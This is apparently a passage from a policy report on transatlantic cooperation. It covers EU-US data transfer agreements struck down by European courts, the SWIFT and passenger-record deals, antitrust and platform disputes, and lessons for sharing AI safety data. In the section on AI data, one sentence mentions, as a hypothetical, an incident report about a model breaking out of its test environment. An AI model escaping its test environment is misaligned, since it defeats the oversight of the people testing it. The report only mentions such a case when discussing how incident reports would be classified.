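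The last question is whether allies will keep cooperating against a rival when it costs them sales. The "rivals first" position assumes that a shared threat makes cooperation easier than a shared rulebook does. If the Dutch, the Japanese and the Americans have struggled to keep common controls on chips even with China as a shared threat, then starting with China doesn't make agreement easier.

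## Data transfer agreements that European courts struck down

In the European Union, a private citizen can get a court to cancel an arrangement that the governments on both sides want to keep. Max Schrems, who was an Austrian law student when he started, has done this twice, both times to an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Court review is a fault line, a recurring domestic cause that has broken or weakened past agreements between allies. In Putnam's terms, a court is a ratifier that rules last, sometimes years after the deal, and nobody can win its approval with a concession on another issue.

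### How an adequacy decision works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies send personal data out of Europe only if the data stays protected. The simplest legal route is an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that a foreign country, or some part of its economy, protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that foreign law must offer "essentially equivalent" protection but need not copy the GDPR. Without an adequacy decision, a company can sign standard contractual clauses, Commission-written terms in which the importer promises to protect the data. A multinational can also ask regulators to approve binding rules for its whole group.

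The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission has never found that the country as a whole protects personal data adequately. Its decisions have instead covered American companies that promise the Department of Commerce to follow a list of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its promise. These arrangements rest on written assurances from the US government, not on a treaty. The Commission adopts a decision based on those assurances, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul it like any other Commission act.

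The trouble comes from American surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad through American phone, email and cloud companies. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. A special court approves the rules for up to a year, and the agencies then pick targets without asking a judge about each one. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, by an official estimate.

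A company can therefore keep every privacy promise and still have to hand over a European's emails. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life (Article 7), personal data (Article 8) and the right to go to court (Article 47). Governments may limit these rights only as far as necessary. A company's promises cannot resolve a conflict between the Charter and an American statute.

### Safe Harbor and the first Schrems judgment

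The Commission adopted the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, on 26 July 2000. Companies signed up to seven principles, such as telling people why they collected their data and letting them see it. Companies could depart from the principles where national security required it, and hardly anyone tested that exception for thirteen years.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing how the agency obtained data from Facebook, Google and others. Schrems complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection regulator, since the company ran its European business from Dublin. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had declared Safe Harbor adequate. The Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether that was a valid reason to refuse.

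In its judgment of 6 October 2015 (case C-362/14), the Court of Justice held that a national regulator must examine such a complaint, although only the Court itself can annul the Commission's decision. The Court then went beyond the question it had been asked and annulled the decision. Its ground was partly procedural, since the Commission had never found that American law and commitments ensured adequate protection. The judges also wrote that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications damages the essence of the right to private life, and that a law leaving people no legal remedy damages the essence of the right to a court.

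More than 4,000 companies had relied on Safe Harbor. European regulators gave the two governments until the end of January 2016 to find a replacement, and most companies switched to standard contractual clauses in the meantime. The switch did nothing to limit surveillance, since the agencies could demand data from an American importer under either arrangement. Enforcement was light. In 2016 the Hamburg regulator fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks maker Punica a total of €28,000 for continuing to rely on Safe Harbor.

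### Privacy Shield and the second

The Commission adopted Privacy Shield on 12 July 2016. Its principles for companies were stricter, but the important additions concerned US intelligence agencies. President Obama had issued a directive in 2014 telling them to respect foreigners' privacy when they collected signals intelligence, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints. In January 2018, when European criticism was well known in Washington, Congress extended Section 702 for six years with few changes.

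Schrems had meanwhile rewritten his complaint to challenge the contractual clauses on which Facebook now relied. On 16 July 2020 (case C-311/18), the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield for two reasons. First, Section 702 and a related executive order set no clear limits on surveillance of foreigners, so the programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary. Second, Obama's directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court, and the ombudsperson was not an adequate substitute because that official reported to the Secretary of State and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

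The Court upheld the contractual clauses, but a company using them must check whether the destination country's law lets the importer keep its promises, and must stop sending data if it does not. American law seems very unlikely to let a cloud company subject to Section 702 keep those promises.

American officials thought the Court was applying a double standard, since European security services also spy and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. They had a point, as no European court has examined the whole of French or German foreign intelligence in the same way. But three months after the judgment, the Court of Justice applied the Charter to French, Belgian and British laws that made telecoms companies retain or hand over data for security purposes, and found that general retention was mostly unlawful.

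This time there was no grace period, so over 5,300 companies immediately lost their legal basis for transfers, and the gap lasted almost three years. Most signed contractual clauses, added encryption or a written risk assessment, and kept transferring data. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, filed 101 complaints against European websites that used Google or Facebook tools, and the Austrian and French regulators ruled the use of Google Analytics illegal. Meta, Facebook's parent company, warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for its transfers since July 2020 and ordered it to stop them. The European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision two months later, before the order took effect.

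The European Commission itself failed to comply with EU rules on data transfers. In January 2025 an EU court ordered it to pay €400 to a German man whose IP address had gone to Meta in 2022, when he used a "sign in with Facebook" button on a Commission website (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*).

Companies kept transferring data after the judgments removed the legal basis for doing so. They accepted the risk because the alternative was to rebuild their businesses. A public authority could not do this, so if a court annulled an agreement under which a government laboratory received data, the laboratory would have to stop receiving it.

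### The Data Privacy Framework

The third arrangement rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. It requires intelligence agencies to collect foreign signals only where this is necessary and proportionate to a listed objective, language close to the Court's own. Europeans can complain to their national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to a civil liberties official under the Director of National Intelligence. Anyone unhappy with the result can go to the Data Protection Review Court, where a special advocate argues the complainant's side before three judges from outside the government, whose decision binds the agencies. Complainants get the same standard reply whether or not the judges found a violation, so they never learn whether they were under surveillance.

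This review court is not part of the American judiciary. The Attorney General set it up by regulation, and a later administration could abolish it the same way. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat watchdog, was supposed to provide an outside check. The order invites the board to review the complaints system every year, and the Attorney General consults it when appointing the judges.

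The Commission adopted its adequacy decision on 10 July 2023. The next day, the Brussels lawyer Etienne Wery predicted in *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA* (2023) that the Court of Justice would probably annul it.

The oversight board was the first part to fail. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but in July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It then paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the FTC, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). On 13 November,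 *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the board's independence from the president.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. The European Commission's adequacy decision describes the FTC as independent and cites the old rule that a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In July, the European Data Protection Board therefore asked the European Commission to review the decision. The campaign group noyb titled its response to the ruling *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026).

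Officials on both sides disagree with noyb. At a privacy conference in November, Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints ever got that far (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said at the same conference that the ruling concerned the commercial side of the framework "rather than the government access side".

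Klingvall is right about the FTC, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield over US government access to data. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is one of the safeguards on government access, and it lost its members before the Supreme Court ruled. More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the current Data Privacy Framework, which gives officials an incentive to sound calm.

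### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the new decision (case T-553/23). He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in his own name (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation.

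The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found enough safeguards in the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, and it accepted that the Attorney General rather than Congress had created the court. On bulk collection, it read the 2020 judgment as requiring that a judge be able to review the surveillance afterwards, which the review court can do.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (case C-703/25 P). EUR-Lex's notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists Ireland and the United States as parties alongside the Commission. The Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026. The framework is still politically fragile and exposed to changes in Washington, as Nash (2025) described it in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*.

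This appeal is a weaker threat than it looks, for two technical reasons. The General Court never decided whether Latombe had the right to sue, so the Court of Justice could rule against him on that ground without reaching the merits. And a court hearing a direct action for annulment considers the facts on the day the Commission adopted its decision. That was in July 2023, when the oversight board had all the members it needed and Slaughter had not yet been dismissed.

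Schrems has always used a different route, through a complaint to a regulator and a reference from a national court. In 2015 the Court of Justice said that in such a case it must also consider what has happened since the decision being challenged. In August 2026 Schrems told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that his team was drafting a new challenge based on Slaughter. When he files it, the judges can consider the dismissals. His two earlier cases took about two years and nearly five years from complaint to judgment, so a ruling before 2029 would be quick.

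### What is left of Section 702

Congress let Section 702, the American surveillance law at the centre of these disputes, expire on 12 June 2026, but approvals issued before that date remain valid for their full term. The surveillance court approved a one-year programme in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewing it without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

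The main proposed reform is a warrant requirement, which would do nothing for Europeans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the warrant would apply only when officials search for Americans' communications. Congress is debating the privacy of American voters, and its members have no European constituents.

If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would come close to what the Court of Justice wanted. But two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Surveillance on presidential authority alone would be harder to defend before the Court than Section 702 was, because the Charter requires limits on rights to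 be laid down by law.

### Passenger records and bank transfers

The two governments have also shared data against terrorism, and those agreements failed early and then recovered.

After the attacks of September 2001, American law required airlines to give US authorities their passenger name records, which include booking details such as the itinerary and means of payment. European airlines risked breaking privacy law at home if they complied, and fines and the loss of their landing rights if they refused. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in May 2004, which the European Parliament had opposed and then challenged in the Court of Justice.

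The Court annulled the EU's approval on 30 May 2006 without ruling on the privacy arguments. It held that the EU had used the wrong legal basis, because its data protection directive and its powers over the internal market did not cover public security. It left the arrangement in effect until 30 September so that diplomats could replace it. The Parliament had won its case but ended up with worse terms, since the 2004 arrangement had limited storage to three and a half years and the 2007 agreement let the Americans keep the records for fifteen.

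In December 2009 the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament a veto over most international agreements, which it soon used on a deal about bank data. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks around the world. The US Treasury had been searching its records for terrorist financing since 2001, in secret until newspapers reported it in 2006. EU governments signed an interim agreement on access to the data the day before the Lisbon Treaty took effect. The agreement applied from 1 February 2010, and on 11 February the Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196.

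Within five months the negotiators had a new text. Europol, the EU's police agency, now checks whether each American request is narrow enough before SWIFT sends any data. A European official in Washington monitors the searches and can block them, and the agreement excludes payments within the euro area's own transfer system. The Parliament approved the agreement in July 2010 by 484 votes to 109. After Snowden's leaks, the Parliament passed a resolution calling for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission declined to suspend it.

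Agreements on airline passenger data also had to be renegotiated. The Parliament delayed its vote on the 2007 agreement with the United States and asked for new talks, then approved a revised text in April 2012. Wery (2016), in *L'accord PNR (données des passagers aériens) avec le Canada est-il illégal ?*, reported the opinion of the Court's legal adviser that the EU could not conclude its draft agreement with Canada as it stood. The Court agreed in July 2017, objecting among other things to the transfer of sensitive data and to storing the records of travellers who had already left Canada. The EU and Canada signed a rewritten text in 2024.

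### How long the agreements lasted

| Agreement | Began | Ended | Lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 | October 2015 | 15 years | Court of Justice, on surveillance and remedies |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | July 2020 | 4 years | Court of Justice, on the same grounds |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | In force | 3 years so far | Appeal pending |
| Passenger records, first | May 2004 | September 2006 | 2 years | Court of Justice, on legal basis |
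| Passenger records, second | July 2007 | June 2012 | 5 years | Replaced after pressure from the Parliament |
| Passenger records, third | July 2012 | In force | 14 years so far | |
| SWIFT, interim | February 2010 | February 2010 | 10 days | Vote in the Parliament |
| SWIFT, second | August 2010 | In force | 16 years so far | |

Safe Harbor's fifteen years flatter it, because it lasted just over two once somebody had challenged it.

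The best explanation of the pattern is whether negotiators could fix what the objectors disliked. The Parliament wanted European checks on the SWIFT searches, and American negotiators could add them to the agreement without asking Congress for a new law. The Court of Justice objected to Section 702, which negotiators could not change, so each new arrangement for commercial data added presidential promises but left the statute as it was.

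American motives also differed. In the terrorism cases, American officials wanted the data badly enough to make concessions for it. It was American companies that wanted the data in the commercial cases, and the agencies that would have had to make concessions were content with existing law.

Luck also explains some of it. The third passenger agreement has features that the Court rejected in Canada's, and the Commission admitted in a 2021 evaluation that it did not fully meet the Court's standard. It survives in part because nobody has challenged it in court. Any Facebook user could complain about Facebook, but it took someone as persistent as Schrems to pursue a complaint for seven years.

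Washington and Brussels both kept to Privacy Shield, as the two players do in the stable version of the enforcement game, but the European Court of Justice struck it down. Threats of tariffs would not have helped, because the court's judges do not answer to the Commission.

### What this means for AI data

The Schrems judgments apply only to personal data. A frontier AI agreement could move test scores, safety documentation and descriptions of a model's dangerous capabilities across the Atlantic, and these contain little personal data. A company might sue to protect trade secrets in them, but users would have no claim.

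The European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract a person's details from it. A French developer such as Mistral might therefore need a legal basis to send an unreleased model to an American government tester. The problem is manageable, since there would be few developers and few transfers, and the tester could work on servers in Europe.

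Incident reports are harder to classify. A report that a model broke out of its test environment doesn't have to mention anyone, but a report that someone used a chatbot to plan an attack is about a person. Governments that commit to sharing incident reports can ask companies to replace names with codes and keep the key in Europe. The Court of Justice made this more attractive in September 2025, when it accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify the people.

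Transferring user logs would conflict directly with the Charter. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and marriages, and the Court rejected Canada's agreement partly over sensitive details in airline bookings, which reveal much less. American developers already hold many Europeans' conversations in the United States, where intelligence agencies can demand them under the surveillance law that led the Court to strike down Privacy Shield. Requiring developers to give such logs to an American safety agency would let another part of the government read them. Litigants would be easy to find, since noyb has already filed complaints against OpenAI over false statements that ChatGPT made about people.

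Data transfers to the other allies are less of a problem. Britain, Japan and Canada have adequacy decisions that no court has annulled, although Canada's covers only commercial organisations. European authorities could probably share logs with the British testing institute sooner, and with less legal risk, than with its American counterpart. A partial coalition might form this way without anyone planning it.

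The history also bears on testing agreements that involve no personal data. The Latombe ruling suggests, at least for now, that a deal is not in danger in European courts merely because it rests on an executive order, since the General Court accepted a review body that exists only by executive act. The judges care about whether individuals can enforce a promise, and a testing agreement makes no promises to individuals. A US president could still cancel such an agreement.

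If governments want to learn from user logs, the SWIFT agreement is the best model available. The American side would describe a narrow search, a European body would check it, and a European official could stop it. A safer version would keep the logs in Europe, run the search there and send only the results to Washington. The EU considered building such a system for bank data after 2010, but in 2013 the Commission decided it was not worth the cost.

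## Antitrust and platform enforcement against the other side's companies

In the data cases, judges undid agreements that both governments wanted to keep, whereas in antitrust a public authority chooses to act against a company from the other side of the Atlantic. Nagrath and Puzder expect such enforcement to damage the rest of the alliance. Two fierce quarrels over aerospace mergers did no lasting damage, but a longer one over digital platforms has spread much further.

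### The competition agreements of 1991 and 1998

On 23 September 1991 the European Commission and the US government signed an agreement on cooperation between their competition authorities, which on the American side are the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division. Each side promised to notify the other of cases that affected the other's important interests, to share information, and to coordinate when both were investigating the same conduct. The agreement also provided for negative comity, in which an authority considers the other side's interests before it acts, and positive comity, in which one authority asks the other to act against conduct on the other's territory. Neither side was obliged to grant such a request. The agreement did not change confidentiality law, so the authorities still needed a company's permission to exchange its confidential information.

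France asked the Court of Justice to annul the agreement, mainly because the treaties let only the Council, which represents national governments, conclude international agreements. The Court agreed on 9 August 1994 (case C-327/91). In April 1995 the Council and the Commission approved the same text together. The judges had objected to the legal basis, as they did with the first agreement on passenger records, and diplomats could fix that without going to Congress.

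The second agreement, of 4 June 1998, was meant to make positive comity more useful. An authority that asks the other side to act will normally suspend its own investigation if the conduct happens mainly on the other side's territory and mainly harms consumers there. The authority that takes the case should try to finish it or bring proceedings within six months. Mergers are excluded because both sides review them under statutory deadlines.

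The only formal request under either agreement came in 1997, before the second one existed. The Justice Department asked the Commission to examine whether Air France and other European airlines were favoring Amadeus, a reservation system they owned, over Sabre, its American competitor. The Commission charged Air France in 1999 and settled with it in July 2000, three years after the request, once the airline had promised Sabre equal terms.

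Authorities have had little reason to make more requests. American and European law both allow an authority to act against foreign conduct that harms its own market, so it rarely needs to ask the other to act. The authority receiving a request would have to spend staff time on a complainant from the other side, and the complainant would usually rather deal with an authority it knows. Authorities more often deferred to each other informally, as in 1996, when the Justice Department let the Commission take the lead against the market research company A.C. Nielsen.

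### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Boeing announced in December 1996 that it would buy McDonnell Douglas, the only other American maker of large passenger jets. Their only other serious competitor was Airbus, a European consortium.

The FTC closed its investigation on 1 July 1997 by four votes to one, without conditions. The majority reasoned that airlines had stopped considering McDonnell Douglas for new orders, so losing the company as a competitor would not raise prices. It was uneasy, though, that American Airlines, Delta and Continental had recently agreed to buy only Boeing jets for 20 years.

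The Commission agreed that McDonnell Douglas was weak but drew a different conclusion. Boeing already had about 64 percent of the market, and the merger would add 6 percent. More importantly, it would raise Boeing's share of jets already in service from 60 to 84 percent, and airlines prefer to stay with a manufacturer whose planes they already fly. Boeing would also gain access to more military research, which it could use in civilian aircraft. The exclusive contracts would keep Airbus from selling to three of the largest customers. The FTC had compared the market with and without McDonnell Douglas as a seller, while the Commission looked at everything that would make Boeing harder to challenge.

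Both sides invoked the 1991 agreement. On 26 June the Commission asked the FTC to take European interests into account, and on 13 July the American government told the Commission that prohibiting the merger could harm US defense. President Clinton hinted at retaliation, and his officials discussed tariffs on European planes and limits on flights to France. The House of Representatives passed a resolution against European interference. Representatives of the member states had advised the Commission to prohibit the merger.

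On 30 July the Commission approved Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, with conditions. Boeing promised not to enforce the three exclusive contracts or sign new ones for ten years, to keep McDonnell Douglas's civil aircraft business in a separate company for ten years, and to license certain patents from publicly funded research to competitors. The Commission left the military side of the merger alone. The threats lapsed, and Washington imposed no tariffs. The compromise was possible partly because the conditions dealt with the exclusive contracts, which had also worried the FTC.

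### General Electric and Honeywell

In October 2000 General Electric (GE), which makes jet engines, agreed to buy Honeywell, which makes avionics and other aircraft parts, for more than $40 billion. Both companies were American. On 2 May 2001 the Justice Department agreed to allow the merger if GE sold Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and let a new company service some of its smaller engines.

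The Commission prohibited the merger on 3 July. It objected partly to overlaps, such as engines for large regional jets, but the public argument was about bundling. GE was strong in engines and Honeywell in avionics, and GE's leasing arm bought more aircraft than any airline.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an airline can buy a GE engine for 10 or a Rolls-Royce engine for 9.5, and will buy Honeywell avionics for 4 either way. With separate sellers, the Rolls-Royce combination costs 13.5 and the GE one 14, so the airline chooses Rolls-Royce. If GE and Honeywell merge and offer their engine and avionics together for 13, the airline switches to GE and saves 0.5.

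The Justice Department counted that saving as a benefit and thought it speculative to predict that large, well-funded competitors would leave the market. The Commission argued that if Rolls-Royce lost enough of these sales to abandon its next engine, airlines would in the long run have fewer suppliers and pay more. Charles James, who headed the antitrust division, replied that the law should protect competition and not competitors.

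President Bush said in June that the European position concerned him. His treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, called it "off the wall", and senators warned of harm to transatlantic relations. Mario Monti, the competition commissioner, replied that politics had no place in the case. GE offered to sell various businesses and, near the end, a minority stake in its leasing arm, but refused to go as far as Monti wanted, and the merger collapsed.

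In December 2005 the EU's lower court upheld the prohibition because of the overlaps, but found that the Commission had not proved its bundling theory (case T-210/01). By then the decision had no practical effect on either company, and Washington never retaliated.

### How the staff relationship recovered

Within four months of the GE decision, American and European officials helped found the International Competition Network, a forum for competition authorities. In October 2002 the three authorities published best practices for reviewing the same merger. They recommended aligning timetables, asking companies for waivers so that staff could discuss confidential evidence, and checking that one side's remedies did not conflict with the other's.

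The Commission also changed its methods. It appointed its first chief competition economist in 2003, and a new merger law and guidelines followed in 2004. American criticism contributed to these changes, but the EU's courts had more influence, since they overturned three of the Commission's merger prohibitions in 2002.

The Commission did not block another merger of two American companies until 2022, when it barred the gene-sequencing company Illumina from keeping the cancer-test developer Grail. The FTC was trying to undo the same deal, so the two authorities had gone two decades without another conflict like the one over GE. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction.

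The dispute was easier to end because it concerned a single merger, and once the Commission had decided, there was nothing left to fight about. Companies planning the next merger also wanted the authorities to agree. American business had been divided too, since United Technologies and Rockwell, both competitors of the merging companies, had lobbied against the GE deal in Brussels.

### From single cases to standing rules

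American companies also started the European case against Microsoft. Sun Microsystems complained in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding information that Sun's servers needed to work with Windows. The US Justice Department was suing Microsoft too, but settled in November 2001. The Commission continued its case and in March 2004 fined Microsoft €497 million, ordered it to share the information and told it to offer a version of Windows without its media player.

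Microsoft complied slowly. Further fines in 2006, 2008 and 2013 brought the total, after one reduction on appeal, to about €2.2 billion. American antitrust officials criticized both the 2004 decision and the 2007 court judgment upholding it. Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, called their criticism of the judgment unacceptable, but the dispute did not spread to trade policy.

The Commission then fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, €4.34 billion in 2018 for the conditions it imposed on makers of Android phones, and €1.49 billion in 2019 over advertising contracts. The EU's lower court later reduced the second fine to €4.125 billion and annulled the third. After the 2018 fine, President Trump complained on social media that Europe was taking advantage of the United States. A week later he and Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's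 president, announced a trade truce at the White House.

Each Google case took about seven years or more from complaint to final judgment, and the market had changed by then. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), the fullest statement of the American complaint, explains that the Commission came to see such cases as too slow and proposed rules that apply in advance. ITIF is the think tank Nagrath writes for.

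Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has imposed rules on "gatekeepers", companies that run a large platform between businesses and consumers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and a service that reaches 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above others' in search results and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeat offenses, without proving that the conduct harmed competition.

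The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers illegal content, advertising transparency and risks to the public. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users have the strictest duties, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of turnover.

In April 2025 the Commission issued the first DMA fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. That September it fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology, under ordinary antitrust law. In December it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google another €890 million under the DMA, for favoring its own services in search and restricting what developers could tell users of its app store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, according to 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, a report for the Chinese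 business outlet Yicai.

A merger decision comes once, but standing rules continue to apply to a gatekeeper, and every finding against it can lead to a compliance deadline and another fine. This gives both Washington and the companies a permanent reason to complain.

### Digital services taxes

Digital services taxes made the quarrel worse. These are levies on the revenue of large online companies, which often pay little profit tax in the countries where their users live. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation that July and reported in December that the tax discriminated against American companies (USTR 2019). It proposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on French goods such as champagne and cheese, then settled on 25 percent for $1.3 billion of goods, and suspended the tariffs before they took effect.

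In June 2020 USTR opened digital services tax investigations into ten more trading partners, including the EU and Britain, as Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* describes. The Biden administration ended the dispute with the main European countries in October 2021. Washington agreed to drop the tariffs and let them keep their taxes until a worldwide agreement on taxing large companies replaced them, but that agreement never took effect.

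Trump's memorandum of February 2025 ordered USTR to consider renewing its digital services tax cases against France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain (EY, 2025). Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) notes that a White House fact sheet named both the DMA and the DSA, so a dispute that began over tax now included competition and content rules.

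Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments under its new digital services tax were due, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. France has kept its own. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine unless France repealed the tax, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported the same threat against EU countries planning similar taxes.

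### The Section 301 investigation

In July 2025 Trump and von der Leyen agreed a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* recounts that the written version included a promise "to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The two sides interpreted this promise differently, and Brussels did not think it had agreed to change the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act.

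Days after the text appeared, Trump threatened countries that hinder American digital companies with "substantial tariffs and export restrictions on chips", according to Fortune (2025). This matters for the "rivals first" position because he was threatening allies with a tool meant for China.

The threat affected the Commission's next decision. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, wanted to postpone the September fine on Google because he feared for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). The Commission delayed the fine by a few days, then announced it quietly. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, took no questions, and the scheduling conflict the Commission gave as the reason does not appear in its records. Trump threatened a Section 301 case anyway, The Hill reported.

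In December, after the fine on X, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, it named companies including the software company SAP, the logistics company DHL, Amadeus (the reservation system in the 1997 comity request) and the AI developer Mistral. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

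USTR opened two investigations covering the EU in March 2026, but they concerned industrial overcapacity and goods made with forced labor. In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July that 25 members of Congress had asked the president for trade investigations.

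The €890 million fine came two days later. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer linked it to two other DMA actions on Google's Android system and search engine, which he called a forced transfer of technology, and said Europe was putting the Turnberry deal in doubt. Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine* reported that Trump promised on 24 July to "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and said the EU would pay "a very big price".

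To open a case that the president has announced, USTR must find grounds, consult an interagency committee and ask the foreign government for talks, as it did in the overcapacity cases (USTR, 2026). It then collects public comments. In the French tax case, a year passed between the opening and the tariff decision. As of early December 2026, USTR did not appear to have opened the digital case. The Section 301 steps it publicized in November concerned overcapacity in 14 economies and an existing case on Brazil. American pressure on the EU had also moved to other subjects, such as the EU's human rights and environmental rules for supply chains, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

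| Dispute | What Washington threatened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 1997 | Tariffs on planes, limits on flights | Approval with conditions, no retaliation |
| GE, 2001 | Harm to relations, no specific measure | Prohibition stood, no retaliation |
| Google Android fine, 2018 | Nothing specific | Trade truce a week later |
| French digital tax, 2019 | Tariffs of up to 100 percent | Suspended, then dropped in a settlement |
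| Canadian digital tax, 2025 | End of trade talks, new tariffs | Canada dropped the tax |
| Google advertising fine, 2025 | Section 301 case | No case opened, fine stood |
| Google DMA fine, 2026 | Section 301 case and high tariffs | Case announced, no tariffs from it by early December |

The United States has imposed far fewer penalties than it has threatened. Europe has kept its laws and issued its fines, and the two sides still cooperate on security. The United States brought the Dutch into talks on the chip supply chain in the same month it threatened Mistral. On this evidence, Nagrath and Puzder exaggerate how much a fine damages the alliance.

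But these disputes now affect other negotiations much more than they did in 2001. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said in Brussels that the EU would have to adjust its digital rules to get lower steel tariffs. The following month newspapers reported that Washington had suspended a technology agreement with Britain, partly over Britain's digital services tax and online rules. The agreement included joint work by the two governments' AI testing institutes. Its suspension is the clearest case so far of a platform dispute affecting cooperation on AI safety, and it happened even though Britain is usually Washington's closest ally.

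A tariff threat can also influence enforcement even if no tariff is imposed. EU companies sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, each extra percentage point of tariff would cost about €5 billion a year, six times the latest Google fine. American importers would pay much of that, but a commissioner weighing a fine against exports will still notice how much larger the tariff cost is.

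The fines have been far below the maximum of 10 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Apple's and Meta's 2025 penalties were each about 0.15 percent, and Google's in 2026 was about 0.25 percent. Some leniency was to be expected for first offenses under a new law, but trade concerns probably influenced the commissioners too.

### Does Europe target American companies?

The best evidence that the DMA was aimed at American companies comes from the European Parliament. Andreas Schwab, who led its work on the law, said in 2021 that legislators should concentrate on the biggest companies and not add a European gatekeeper "just to please Biden". At the end of 2025, five of the seven gatekeepers were American, and a sixth, the travel site Booking, was based in Amsterdam but had an American parent. The seventh was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ITIF (2026) calls the resulting penalties "resource-extractive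 fines".

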